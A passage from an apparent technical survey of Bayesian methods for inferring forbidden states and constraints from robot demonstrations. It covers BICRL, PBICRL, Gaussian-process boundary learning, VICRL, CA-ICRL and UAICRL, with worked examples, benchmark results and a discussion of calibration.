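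Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. They also propose a hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the domain and then combines the results, and they describe it as accurate and computationally efficient. Dividing the domain helps because it leaves far fewer sets of forbidden cells to consider. For four rooms of 25 cells, there are 134 million sets in total if the learner takes one room at a time, and about 10³⁰ if it takes them together. The benefit presumably depends on where the domain is divided. If the way round the rug goes through the next room, a learner that looks at one room alone has no alternative route to compare with.

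### Ranking demonstrations instead of planning

Papadimitriou and Brown's method, Preference-Based BICRL (PBICRL), removes the planning step but requires a person to sort demonstrations into groups from best to worst. The groups might be deliveries that break no rule, deliveries that cross the rug, and deliveries that knock over a vase. The learner then looks for penalties that give demonstrations in better groups higher rewards.

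For a demonstration i from a better group and j from a worse one, the probability that a person prefers i is

P(i over j) = exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(βR̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βR̄ⱼ))

R̄ is the average reward per step, including the proposed penalties. Averaging accounts for demonstrations having different lengths. The number m is a *margin*, which is larger for pairs of groups that differ more in severity. With m = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. It is fitted only to which demonstration is better, not by how much, so it can give a minor violation and a disastrous one similar penalties. A margin makes the penalties differ more, because it takes a larger difference in average reward to reach the same probability. With β = 1, a probability of 0.73 requires a difference of 1 without a margin and a difference of 4 with a margin of 3.

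The sampler switches markers and shifts penalties as before, but to evaluate a proposal it only adds up the rewards along recordings it already has. It compares likelihoods alone, which amounts to giving every hypothesis the same prior. Sorting demonstrations into groups also saves the person the effort of comparing pairs. In one test, 180 demonstrations in three groups of 60 gave the learner 10,800 comparisons.

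That test used a point moving across a plane towards a goal, with a penalty of 10 for entering one region and 100 for entering another. Papadimitriou and Brown compared PBICRL with an earlier Bayesian preference method that has penalties but no on/off markers. The earlier method gave penalties to features that were not constraints, while PBICRL identified the two real constraints. PBICRL's penalty estimates improved once it had suitable margins.

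The program set the margins using the information that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups. It ran the whole inference for each of a range of margins and kept those that reproduced this ratio. Repeating the inference uses up some of the computing time that the method saves. The ratio matched the true rewards in the simulation, and the demonstrations came from trained policies, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a person's rough sense of how much worse one accident is than another.

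Papadimitriou and Brown tested PBICRL on two simulated running robots, where the task was to locate a line that the robot should not cross. They compared PBICRL with Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which alternates between planning and inferring constraints.

| Robot | Squared error, ICL | Squared error, PBICRL | Time, ICL | Time, PBICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (line at 8) | 69.7 | 0.07 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
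| Ant (line at 10) | 103.4 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

ICL's errors mean that it put the line close to where the robots started. PBICRL was six to seven times faster, a large gain but less than the "order of magnitude" in the paper's text. The accuracy comparison is uneven because PBICRL was given 100 good demonstrations and 100 identified as bad, while ICL was given 200 that were supposed to be good, some of which crossed the line. Knowing which runs went too far provides most of the information needed to locate a single line.

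PBICRL was less reliable with little data. With 20 demonstrations per group, its squared error on HalfCheetah averaged 51 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 99. This would result if four runs had small errors and one had a very large error. With 50 per group, the error was 0.13.

PBICRL's formula seriously limits what it can learn from absences. If no demonstration goes onto the rug, the rug's penalty appears in none of the rewards, so the likelihood is the same whatever the penalty is. The sampler would accept every proposed change to the rug's marker, and the marker would be on in about half of the samples. This would happen whether p0 for the rug is 0.01 or 0.99, because PBICRL does not predict what the person would have done without the rule. To provide evidence of the rule, someone has to walk on the rug and put that delivery in a worse group. That is easy enough with a rug,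 but few people would want to record the equivalent demonstration for a hot stove.

### Rules that hold for part of a task

Someone carrying a full cup keeps it level until they put it down, but they can swing an empty cup about on the way back. A learner that expects each rule to hold throughout would see the empty cup tilted and conclude that there was no rule. Park and colleagues deal with this by splitting a single demonstration into subtasks, each with its own goal and constraints that apply only during that subtask.

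Their method uses *Gibbs sampling*, a form of MCMC that redraws some of the unknowns while holding the rest fixed. It alternates between redrawing which subtask each recorded step belongs to, given the current goals and constraints, and redrawing each subtask's goal and constraints, given the steps that belong to it. Choices that make the recorded actions more probable, under the same formula with Q as above, are more likely to be drawn. The model excludes forbidden moves altogether, so these constraints are hard.

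The number of subtasks doesn't have to be set beforehand. Under the prior, a step joins an existing subtask with a probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a number η. If the other 20 steps are split 12 and 8, and η is 1, the step joins the first subtask with probability 12/21, joins the second with probability 8/21, and starts a new one with probability 1/21. Raising η leads to more subtasks.

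A constraint in this method requires a measured feature, such as the angle between a tool and a pipe, to stay within a set distance of its average during the subtask. To keep the computation manageable, the program solves the planning problems in advance for a grid of possible goals and feature values, then looks up the solution for the nearest grid point during sampling. It also considers only two options for each subtask, either constraining all the features that stayed steady or constraining none.

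With five steady features, that leaves 2 combinations to consider instead of 32, but the learner can't separate a rule from a coincidence. If the person carrying the cup happened to stay one metre from the wall, and distance from the wall is one of the features, the learner will require both the level cup and the distance, or neither. Park and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing features that are likely to matter and leaving out absolute positions.

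In the main test, a robot arm had to pass a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe and then tried 100 starting positions on each of several other pipes. The method that inferred constraints succeeded 97 or 98 times on a pipe with a 180-degree bend, depending on η, and 95 or 98 times on a pipe with several bends. A version with subgoals but no constraints failed every time on both. A reward designed by hand succeeded 16 times on the pipe with the 180-degree bend and never on the other. The constraint of keeping the clamp in line with the pipe carried over to new shapes, while a list of places to reach did not. These figures measure whether the robot finished the task, so an unnecessary constraint that did no harm on these pipes would not show up in them.

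### Rules about order

Some rules don't forbid any state or action by itself. For example, "Close the gate before letting the dog out" permits an open gate at some times and a dog in the garden at others. A hypothesis that expresses such a rule has to be a logical formula about which events must come before others, perhaps combined with formulas about what to avoid throughout.

The Bayesian calculation stays the same. Suppose a person has three chores, including the gate and the dog, and would otherwise do them in random order. The rule allows three of the six possible orders, so each demonstration that follows it doubles the odds that the rule exists, and ten multiply them by 1,024. The size of the increase again depends on what the person would have done without the rule. If the gate is on the way to the dog and the person would close it first nine times out of ten anyway, ten demonstrations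 multiply the odds by only 2.9.

The number of hypotheses also grows quickly here. Five chores allow 4,231 consistent sets of before-and-after rules, even without rules about places. Evaluating one set can take much less computation than replanning a route. If all the orders a set permits are equally likely, the learner only has to count them.

| Approach | What a hypothesis contains | Work for each proposal | What counts as evidence |
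|---|---|---|---|
| BICRL | a set of constraints | solve a planning problem | recorded actions, including fragments |
| PBICRL | a marker and a penalty for each candidate | add up rewards along recordings | demonstrations ranked by a person, including violations |
| Subgoals with local constraints | a goal and constraints for each subtask | look up a plan made in advance | one complete demonstration |
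| Rules about order | a formula about sequence and avoidance | check or count the permitted orders | demonstrations that show the order of events |

If a robot has only watched ten safe deliveries, PBICRL can't infer constraints because it has no violations to rank against them. BICRL can learn from what the person did not do, but it has to plan to do so. A designer whose robot takes hours to plan, and who can get a few staged violations, may reasonably prefer PBICRL.

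## How does the inference work when states are continuous?

For a robot arm or a drone, a list of cells that might be forbidden becomes far too long. Dividing the range of each joint in a seven-joint arm into ten gives ten million cells, and they are still coarse. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and the hand is a metre away, each cell covers about 30 cm of the hand's movement. Fifty demonstrations of 30 steps would enter at most 1,500 cells. Nearly all the rest would be ambiguous absences, meaning places missing from the demonstrations for reasons that can't be determined from the data. A learner that judged each cell separately couldn't apply what it learned about one cell to its neighbour.

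Researchers therefore replace the list with a function over states. In one version, a state is permitted where a function g is zero or less and forbidden where g is positive. To forbid the area of a round table with a radius of one metre, g could be 1 minus the distance in metres from the table's centre. In another version, Anwar and colleagues give each state and action a score between 0 and 1. A function can also depend on more than position. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the example of merging on a motorway, where a safe gap is shorter in slow, dense traffic and longer in bad weather.

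A Bayesian learner needs a distribution over such functions. One way to get it starts from the places where a path touches a boundary.

### Finding where a path presses against a boundary

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, look for *tight points*, the points of a demonstration that lie exactly on the boundary of the unknown constraint. They assume that the learner knows the cost the demonstrator was minimizing and the equations of motion, and that each demonstration is locally optimal. Such a path satisfies the KKT conditions. With xₜ for the state at step t and c for the cost of the whole path, these are:

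- g(xₜ) ≤ 0. Every point on the path is permitted.
- λₜ ≥ 0. The multiplier λₜ measures how hard the unknown constraint pushes at step t, and it can only push outwards.
- λₜ g(xₜ) = 0. The constraint pushes only where the path touches the boundary.
- ∇c + λₜ∇g(xₜ) + (similar terms for the known constraints) = 0. Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The constraints must balance any pull towards a lower cost.

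Suppose a person walks past the north side of the table, and the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of their steps. This cost is lowest when each point is midway between its neighbours. Three successive points, in metres from the table's centre, are (−0.2, 0.98), (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.98). The midpoint of the outer two is (0, 0.98), so moving the middle point 2 cm towards the table would lower the cost. The person didn't do that, so something must be in the way. At the middle point, ∇c is (0, 0.08), so λ∇g must be (0, −0.08) to cancel it. Therefore g rises towards the south, into the table.

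A bend in a real vehicle's path may come from the steering rather than an unknown constraint. For each step, the program sets the unknown constraint's multipliers to zero and checks whether the known constraints alone can balance the last equation. If they can't, the point is tight. In a test with a simulated car, one demonstration curved without touching any boundary, and the program correctly attributed the curve to the car's dynamics.

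If the assumptions hold, the check never marks a point as tight by mistake, but it can miss tight points. When someone walks straight along a flat wall, each point on their path is midway between its neighbours, so nothing appears to push on them. The few tight points the program missed in the car test were on flat stretches of the boundary.

The program finds the direction of the push by setting λ to 1 at every tight point and solving for ∇g. It cannot determine the gradient's true length because λ and ∇g appear only as a product. Sometimes the direction is also uncertain, for example just before a car leaves the boundary, where braking and turning could explain part of the push. Chou and colleagues therefore search for a second gradient that also satisfies the equations but points in a different direction, and discard the tight point if they find one.

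### Filling in the rest with a Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. It starts from the assumption that nearby points have similar values. The learner then gives it two facts about each remaining tight point: g is zero there, and its gradient is the one just recovered. At any other point z, the GP's estimate and variance are

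mean(z) = k(z, X) K⁻¹ Y

variance(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, X) K⁻¹ k(X, z)

X is the set of tight points, and Y contains the zeros and gradients. The function k measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and K is the table of these values for all the observations, plus a little noise. Y does not appear in the variance, so once the GP's settings are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the tight points are.

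Take the single tight point on the north edge of the table, with a gradient of length 1 towards the centre. Let the prior have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 everywhere, with a correlation of exp(−d²/2) between points d metres apart. The posterior variance at distance d from the tight point is then 1 − (1 + d²)exp(−d²).

| Place | True g | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that it is forbidden |
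|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, 0.5 m north of the table | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 m inside the north edge | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| Centre of the table | 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| South edge | 0 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Floor, 1 m south of the table | −1 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Nobody has walked south of the table, so the probability for the open floor there stays almost exactly at its prior of 0.5. If a second person walks past the south side and touches the south edge, that probability drops to 0.13. The probability at the table's centre rises above 0.999, although no one could have tested it, because a smooth function that rises inwards from both edges is likely to be positive between them. This works only for small obstacles. If the table had a radius of three metres, the same two tight points would leave the probability at its centre at 0.53.

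These probabilities may be inaccurate because the learner can't recover the gradient's length, and the length it uses may be wrong by a different factor at each tight point. If the gradient in the example had length 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the floor just north of the table would have a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.003. Refitting the GP's overall scale corrects an error shared by all the gradients, but not errors that vary from point to point.

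The method also makes little use of the places that people cross freely, even though a crossing is the surest evidence that a place is permitted. It treats only tight points as observations. It uses the other visited points only to penalize GP settings that make those points look forbidden.

### How accurate were the learned boundaries?

Chou and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: wiping a hollow cup, driving a car below an altitude limit on hilly ground, flying a drone around two boxes, flying a drone around a tree, and moving a three-joint arm past an obstacle. They compared it with an earlier KKT method that builds the forbidden region out of boxes. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of states that were forbidden but marked as permitted (false negatives), then the percentage that were permitted but marked as forbidden (false positives). In the "cautious" column,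 a state counts as permitted only if its mean is at least two standard deviations below zero.

| Task | Demonstrations | GP mean | GP, cautious | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 4 | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 |
| Car | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
| Drone, two boxes | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Drone, tree | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| Arm | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

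The Gaussian process (GP) mean was accurate on all five. The box method did best only where the obstacle really was two boxes and the program was given that fact. A neural network trained on the same tight points, of which there were only about a hundred, marked almost everything as permitted and missed 11% to 53% of states.

Most of the GP's mistakes were far from any tight point, especially inside obstacles. The learned boxes were hollow, for the same reason as the centre of the three-metre table. They also had false ripples, because a smooth function can't reproduce a sharp corner. The paper's probabilities rest on the assumption that the true constraint is a typical draw from the GP, which isn't true of a box.

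Being cautious removed nearly all false negatives, but on the car task it wrongly marked 65% of states as forbidden. A cautious robot would have to stay close to the demonstrated paths. Chou and colleagues say this can be desirable, since there may be constraints that no demonstration touched, but they also list needless restriction as a limitation.

An optimization program produced all the demonstrations, so they satisfied the KKT conditions almost exactly. A person's path wobbles, and a wobble across open floor looks like a series of small pushes from an obstacle that isn't there. The GP's variance doesn't account for this, since it reflects distance from the points identified as tight, not doubt about whether the constraint is really tight there.

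### A neural network that outputs a distribution

The benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues proposes variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), which needs neither equations of motion nor tight points. For each state and action, its neural network outputs two positive numbers, u and v, which define a *Beta distribution* over the score. The average score is u/(u + v), and a larger total means less uncertainty. With u = v = 1, every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while with u = v = 50, the score is very probably between 0.4 and 0.6. A network that outputs only a single score would give 0.5 in both cases.

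"Variational" means that the program doesn't sample from the posterior, as MCMC does. It looks for the closest match to the posterior within a family of simpler distributions. Training follows the usual ICRL loop. In each round, the program draws scores from the current Beta distributions and trains a policy in a simulator to respect them. It then adjusts the network as Anwar and colleagues do, but also penalizes Beta distributions that have moved far from the prior. The adjustment aims to maximize

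E[log P(demonstrations given the scores)] − KL(learned distribution, prior)

where E is an average over the drawn scores and KL measures how far apart two distributions are.

VICRL's uncertainty is less dependable than a GP's where there is no data. A GP's variance returns to its prior value far from the observations, as it did south of the table. VICRL sums its penalty over the state-action pairs in the data, so nothing forces the network back to the prior elsewhere. Each pair also has its own Beta distribution, so the output doesn't show how the constraints on different states depend on each other.

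### What the benchmark found

Liu and colleagues tested four methods on five simulated robots and on a motorway simulator built from recordings of German traffic. No one knows exactly which rules the recorded drivers followed, so the demonstrations came from programs trained to respect a known limit, such as a maximum speed of 40 metres per second.

VICRL's policies broke the true constraint in fewer runs than the single-score method's policies on six of the seven tasks. VICRL's rate was 0% on a two-legged running robot, compared with 40% for the single-score method, and 24% on the motorway speed limit, compared with 31%. On a swimming robot, VICRL still broke the constraint in 59% of runs. These rates also include failures of control, since a policy can break a constraint that the learner inferred correctly.

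The results were less encouraging on 7 by 7 grids, where the researchers could compare the inferred constraints directly with the true ones. Most methods, including VICRL, learned to behave much like the expert, but the constraints they inferred differed substantially from the true ones and were usually too large. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the right constraints.

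Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rule-breaking demonstrators by having the experts act at random some of the time, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of demonstrations contained a violation. The learned policies then broke the constraint much more often. The single-score method was the most robust, though it too did much worse at 80%. VICRL's distribution over constraints did not make it more robust than that method, probably because its likelihood, like those of the other methods, assumes that every demonstration obeys the rules.

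Noise in the dynamics did less harm. The researchers added random noise to every movement at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the methods generally tolerated it until it reached about 0.1. For two of them, including the single-score method, moderate noise reduced violations because it led to stricter constraints. Stricter constraints are safer for the robot but probably also mean more false positives.

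### Assumptions and cost

| | GP from tight points | VICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | known equations, no randomness | a simulator, which may be random |
| Aim of the task | known cost with a known gradient | known reward |
| Demonstrator | exactly locally optimal | Boltzmann-rational |
| What counts as evidence | places where a path presses on a boundary | differences between the expert and the learner's own policy |
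| Computing time | half a second for the KKT equations, plus fitting the GP | 2 to 4 hours per run for robots, 10 to 12 for driving |

The GP method is quick with a few tight points but scales badly. In three dimensions, each tight point supplies a zero and three gradient components, so 100 points supply 400 numbers. The time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of that count, so 1,000 tight points would take about 1,000 times as long. The method also needs more tight points in higher dimensions. With ten points along each dimension of the boundary, covering the boundary of a region takes about ten points in two dimensions but about a million in seven. VICRL avoids this calculation, but it needs long training in a simulator, during which the policy will break constraints.

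Recent work has eased some of these limits. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies the GP method to a seven-joint arm, in simulation and on a real robot, and needs fewer demonstrations because it chooses where they start and end. It also samples whole functions from the GP, which preserves the dependence between values at different places. The method still requires known dynamics, a known cost and locally optimal demonstrations.

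Zhang and colleagues use a learned model instead of known equations of motion. When they knew the form of the constraint and had to find only one number, a single demonstration was often enough. For a running robot that had to stay on one side of a line at −3, they recovered −2.98. For a swimming robot avoiding a round obstacle with a radius of 0.2, they recovered 0.22. For a four-legged robot, they put the line at −2.05 instead of −3, and that robot's demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well.

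Counterfactual KKT can train a neural network when the form of the constraint is unknown, which took five to ten minutes per run. With the full KKT equations, training broke down on two robots and produced very poor policies on the others, so the experiments used a simplified version that treats each step separately. The result is a single constraint, with no distribution over alternatives. A designer who lacks equations of motion and wants to know how uncertain each constraint is would still need something like VICRL and a simulator to train it in.

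## How can a confident prohibition be told from a guess?

A probability near the middle can come from different kinds of records. The open floor south of the table ended at 0.51 because nobody had walked there and the learner had started from 0.5. In the house with three routes, four deliveries raised the rug's probability from 0.1 to 0.50. If the person in the hallway turns right five times and then left once, over the rug, the probability of a rule is 0.64, because the single crossing cancels most of the effect of the five detours. Someone needs to visit the south floor, while the hallway record should make the designer wonder whether the learner's model of the person is wrong.

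A learner could make these cases distinguishable by reporting three things for each region:

- the posterior
- how far the demonstrations have moved it from the prior, measured by the factor by which they multiplied the odds
- how much it changes under other assumptions that a reasonable designer might have made

The table does this for the ten deliveries. The last column uses a different nominal model. For the rug, the person in the model prefers the other route for its light. For the other two places, the person pays less attention to distance (β = 0.1).

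| Place | Posterior | Odds multiplied by | With a prior of 0.01 | With a prior of 0.5 | With another nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.99 | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| Far corner | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Locked room | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The rug's posterior hardly depends on the prior, but it depends heavily on the two routes being equally attractive. A designer who wants to be sure of the rule should check that, perhaps by taking up the rug and recording a few more deliveries. The corner and the locked room have almost the same posterior, and nearly all of it comes from the prior. The difference is that the corner's value is sensitive to how much people wander, which the designer could measure, while no value of β moves the locked room's. (The variance of a Gaussian process does part of this job.)

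### Keeping every constraint that fits

Another way to separate evidence from assumption is to do without probabilities. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations. They call a state *guaranteed unsafe* if all of these constraints forbid it and *guaranteed safe* if all of them permit it. The demonstrations leave the status of any other state undetermined.

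As in the 2018 method, a constraint fits if it permits every state the demonstrator visited and forbids at least one state on every path that would have scored better on the task. But the constraints now come from a family of shapes, such as boxes with unknown edges. To classify a state, the program searches for a fitting constraint that permits it and another that forbids it. The state is guaranteed unsafe if no fitting constraint permits it, and guaranteed safe if none forbids it. If both searches succeed, the answer is "unsure".

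Suppose a person has stood at 2 m and 8 m along a corridor, and the better paths they passed up show that 4 m and 6 m are forbidden. If the forbidden area is one unbroken stretch, it starts between 2 and 4 m and ends between 6 and 8 m. Everything from 4 to 6 m is guaranteed unsafe, including places not tested by any path. Everything before 2 m and beyond 8 m is guaranteed safe, and the areas between 2 and 4 m and between 6 and 8 m are undetermined.

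Chou and colleagues prove that these labels are correct under certain conditions:

- The demonstrations break no rule, and the learner knows the cost and how far from optimal the demonstrator may be. Otherwise, a cheaper path might be safe.
- The family of shapes includes the true constraint.
- Time moves in discrete steps. If the program samples a continuous motion at intervals, some of the states it calls guaranteed unsafe may lie just outside the forbidden area.

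The condition on shapes is the hardest to check. If the corridor has two short forbidden stretches, one around 4 m and one around 6 m, a learner that assumes a single stretch will wrongly label 5 m guaranteed unsafe. Allowing too many shapes makes no label false but leaves fewer labels. With two stretches allowed, 5 m becomes undetermined, and so does 1 m, because the second stretch could be there. The demonstrations can't set an upper limit on the number of shapes, because part of the constraint may lie far from every demonstration.

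When the number of boxes is unknown, the program uses the fewest that fit the demonstrations. In one test, the U-shaped area needed three boxes, but after two demonstrations the program was using only two and marked some permitted floor as guaranteed unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to use three boxes. The errors disappeared, and the guaranteed regions became smaller.

In another test, the forbidden area was a diagonal "I", which no finite number of boxes with horizontal and vertical sides can match exactly. The program needed six boxes to fit four demonstrations and recovered the area well, but a neural network was about as accurate.

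In the tests on an arm and a drone, the program started with the correct constraint shape. From seven computed demonstrations of a seven-joint arm, it learned limits on the hand's position and angle, and all of its guaranteed labels were correct. From two demonstrations of a drone, it recovered the limits on three rotation speeds exactly. The theorem guarantees this accuracy when its conditions hold, so the more informative test used five demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. To allow for imperfect planning, the program treated a path as unsafe only if its objective value (the quantity being minimized) was less than 90% of that of the person's path, but it still marked slightly too much as unsafe.

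Chou and colleagues chose most of their demonstrations to be informative. When they instead used 35 random pairs of start and goal for the U-shape, the guaranteed-unsafe region grew more slowly because many paths never came near the constraint, but the labels were about as accurate.

In the house with ten deliveries, this method would leave the rug, the corner and the locked room all undetermined. The route over the rug takes no less effort than the one the person took, a trip to the corner takes more, and nobody can walk through a locked door. A guaranteed label has the advantage of not depending on a prior, but the method doesn't count the ten detours around the rug as evidence that the rug is off limits.

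### Planning through the undetermined part

The guaranteed-safe region may also be too small to move in. For an arm in a cluttered home, there may be no path that is safe under every constraint that fits. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, therefore put a probability distribution over those constraints:

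b(θ) = p(θ) / (total prior probability of all constraints that fit)

θ stands for the numbers that describe a constraint, and p is the prior. A constraint now fits if the demonstrations satisfy the KKT conditions under it, and b(θ) is zero if θ doesn't fit. The planner searches for the path with the lowest objective value that is safe with at least a chosen probability, and updates b when the robot's sensors detect or rule out an obstacle.

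In the corridor, a uniform prior makes every end point between 6 and 8 m equally likely, so 7.5 m is forbidden with probability 0.25. This figure comes from restricting the prior to constraints that fit the demonstrations. The formula treats the demonstrations as equally probable under each of those constraints, so it ignores how surprising it is that they never enter a particular area. Ten deliveries around the rug are optimal with or without a rule, so the probability that the rug is forbidden would stay at its prior of 0.10, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model gives 0.99. The probabilities from this method and BICRL are not comparable, even for the same record.

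The distribution was useful for planning. In a simulated maze, five demonstrations showed roughly where five obstacles were but little about their size. A drone using the distribution reached the goal at an average cost of 1.28, against 6.29 for a planner that stayed in the guaranteed-safe region and 5.51 for an optimistic one that explored a likely dead end. In another test, a drone using the distribution carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. It broke 0.54 constraints on average, compared with 1.30 for a planner that tried to satisfy a random sample of the possible constraints and 9.10 for one that avoided only guaranteed-unsafe states. For these comparisons, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from those that fit the demonstrations, which is the same distribution the planner uses, but real obstacles may not follow it.

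In a third test, a simulated arm accidentally hit a box that was missing from its one-obstacle model. No single box could then explain all the data, so the program switched to two. New data can reveal in this way that the assumed family of shapes is wrong, though in this test the data came from a collision.

### Choosing a confidence level

VICRL gives each state and action a Beta distribution over its score, but the distribution's average doesn't show how much data it is based on. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents CA-ICRL, a method that uses a low percentile instead. In CA-ICRL, a path's score represents the share of people who would judge the path safe. The user sets a confidence level λ, and the method replaces the score with the value that the true share exceeds with probability λ.

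With λ = 90%, this value is the 10th percentile of the Beta distribution. If the average is 0.9, the 10th percentile is 0.77 when u = 9 and v = 1, but 0.86 when u = 90 and v = 10. A path with little data behind it therefore gets a lower score, and the constraint is stricter there. A neural network sets u and v by comparing the path with every demonstration and adding up fractional counts for and against the path being safe.

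The method aims to infer a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ. More demonstrations should allow a looser constraint at the same λ. The user also sets a reward that the robot must earn. If the best policy under the inferred constraint earns less than that, the method treats the demonstrations as too few. Without the reward target, a constraint that forbids everything would pass, because it is always at least as strict as the true one.

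For the same reason, the confidence level applies to what the constraint permits. If CA-ICRL permits the hallway at 90%, the user has some reason to trust that permission, but it may forbid the far corner only because nobody has been there. Raising λ makes a robot safer by adding prohibitions, which tend to be those with the weakest support. Someone who wants to know which rules people follow should therefore expect more false positives at 90% than at 50%.

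The researchers tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots and two motorway tasks, with 50 repetitions each. At a confidence level of 70%, the share of runs that broke the true constraint during training fell below 30% for every robot task except a pendulum, which was hard for all the methods. On a two-legged robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward at each step. At a fixed level of 80%, reward rose as demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, but increasing them to 20,000 added little.

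The researchers take a violation rate below 30% as a sign that the 70% level was accurate. This is indirect evidence at best, because a policy may never go near a place that the inferred constraint wrongly permits, and it may also violate a limit that the learner inferred correctly.

### Lack of data and random outcomes

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data, and more data can remove it. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that it appears in constraint inference when the model has to score states and actions outside its training data. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world, such as the chance of slipping, and remains however much data the learner has. In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) argue that earlier methods handled at most one of the two, and that each kind of uncertainty distorts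 the result differently.

Randomness can lead a learner to infer false prohibitions next to the real one. If a step beside the rug sometimes ends on it, a careful person keeps well clear of the edge. A learner that limits only the average cost of violations may plan to walk closer, and the usual loop would then treat the person's greater distance as a sign that the floor beside the rug is forbidden too. Xu and Liu's method, UAICRL, predicts the whole distribution of the total cost and limits its average over the worst outcomes. Suppose a route has a one in ten chance of a violation that costs 1. Its average cost is 0.1, but its average over the worst quarter of outcomes is 0.4. With a limit of 0.2, the route is allowed under the usual method but not under UAICRL, so the learner plans to keep its distance as the person does.

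The learned constraint is arbitrary in places that neither the expert nor the learner's plans have covered, because there is no data there. Xu and Liu measure this by switching off random parts of the network many times and comparing the resulting scores. If every version of the network gives a path 0.5, knowing the true label wouldn't help the learner decide which version is right, and the measure is 0 bits. If half the versions give 0.99 and half give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the measure is 0.92 bits. The training objective discourages confident scores on unfamiliar paths. The method also trains a second model to generate new paths that resemble the expert's or the learner's, and adds them to the data.

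These generated paths can stop the network from forbidding parts of the floor just because a small set of demonstrations missed them. In a grid that Xu and Liu show, the inferred map had fewer needless prohibitions than the one from the single-score method. But the model generates the paths from the original recordings alone, so they contain no new information about the rules. A drop in measured uncertainty after adding them could partly be overconfidence.

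In three grids where a random action occasionally replaced the chosen one, UAICRL broke the constraint in 7% to 38% of runs, compared with 19% to 53% for VICRL and 27% to 73% for the single-score method. UAICRL had the lowest rate in all six combinations of grid and noise level, but it still broke the constraint in more than a third of runs in the hardest grid. When Xu and Liu gave the planner the true constraints, limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average usually reduced violations. Part of UAICRL's improvement therefore comes from more careful planning and doesn't show that the inferred constraints were more accurate.

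### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A learner's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the regions it gives a 0.8 probability of being forbidden really are forbidden. Testing this requires many cases in which the true rules are known.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated houses have a rule against walking on the rug, and each house has ten recorded deliveries. People without the rule cross the rug half of the time, which is also the rate in the learner's model. On average, fewer than one of the 900 houses without the rule will produce ten deliveries that all miss the rug. The learner assigns the rule a probability of 0.99 in about 101 houses, and it is well calibrated because the rule exists in 100 of them.

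Now suppose that people without the rule like the light on the other route and cross the rug on only 5% of deliveries. In about 539 of the 900 houses without the rule, none of the ten deliveries will cross the rug. The learner will still assign a probability of 0.99 to the rule in each of these houses, as it does in the 100 houses that have the rule. Only 16% of these 639 houses actually have it.

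An exact posterior always passes such a test on average if the simulated rules come from its prior and the simulated people behave as its model assumes. The test therefore checks the computation but can't reveal a wrong nominal model. Chou and colleagues report that counted violations supported their planner's safety probabilities in the loaded drone experiment, but the true constraints there came from the planner's own distribution.

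*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports a test without this built-in agreement. It uses 500 generated paths for each simulated robot, half of which break the true constraint, and sorts them into five bins by the probability the model gave them. It then compares accuracy with stated confidence in each bin and averages the gaps. The paper's method, CA-ICRL, had a smaller average gap than VICRL on four robots and a similar one on the pendulum.

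This is useful evidence about whole paths, but it doesn't show whether a probability for a particular region is reliable. The even split also affects the probabilities. If a model calibrated on that mix gives a path an 80% chance of breaking the constraint, the figure should be only 17% where one path in twenty breaks it. The test also didn't check the confidence level. That would require fitting the constraint to many fresh sets of demonstrations and counting how often it covers everything that is really forbidden. At a setting of 70%, it should do so at least 70% of the time.

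## What can no number of demonstrations settle?

A perfectly calibrated learner may still be unable to find out whether the locked room has a rule. Because the room's p0 is zero, the learner's probability that there is a rule stays at the designer's prior. The uncertainty is still epistemic, since there is a fact about the house that the learner doesn't know. But more demonstrations with the door locked can't reveal it, so someone has to unlock the door or tell the learner the rule.

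### A rule or a strong dislike?

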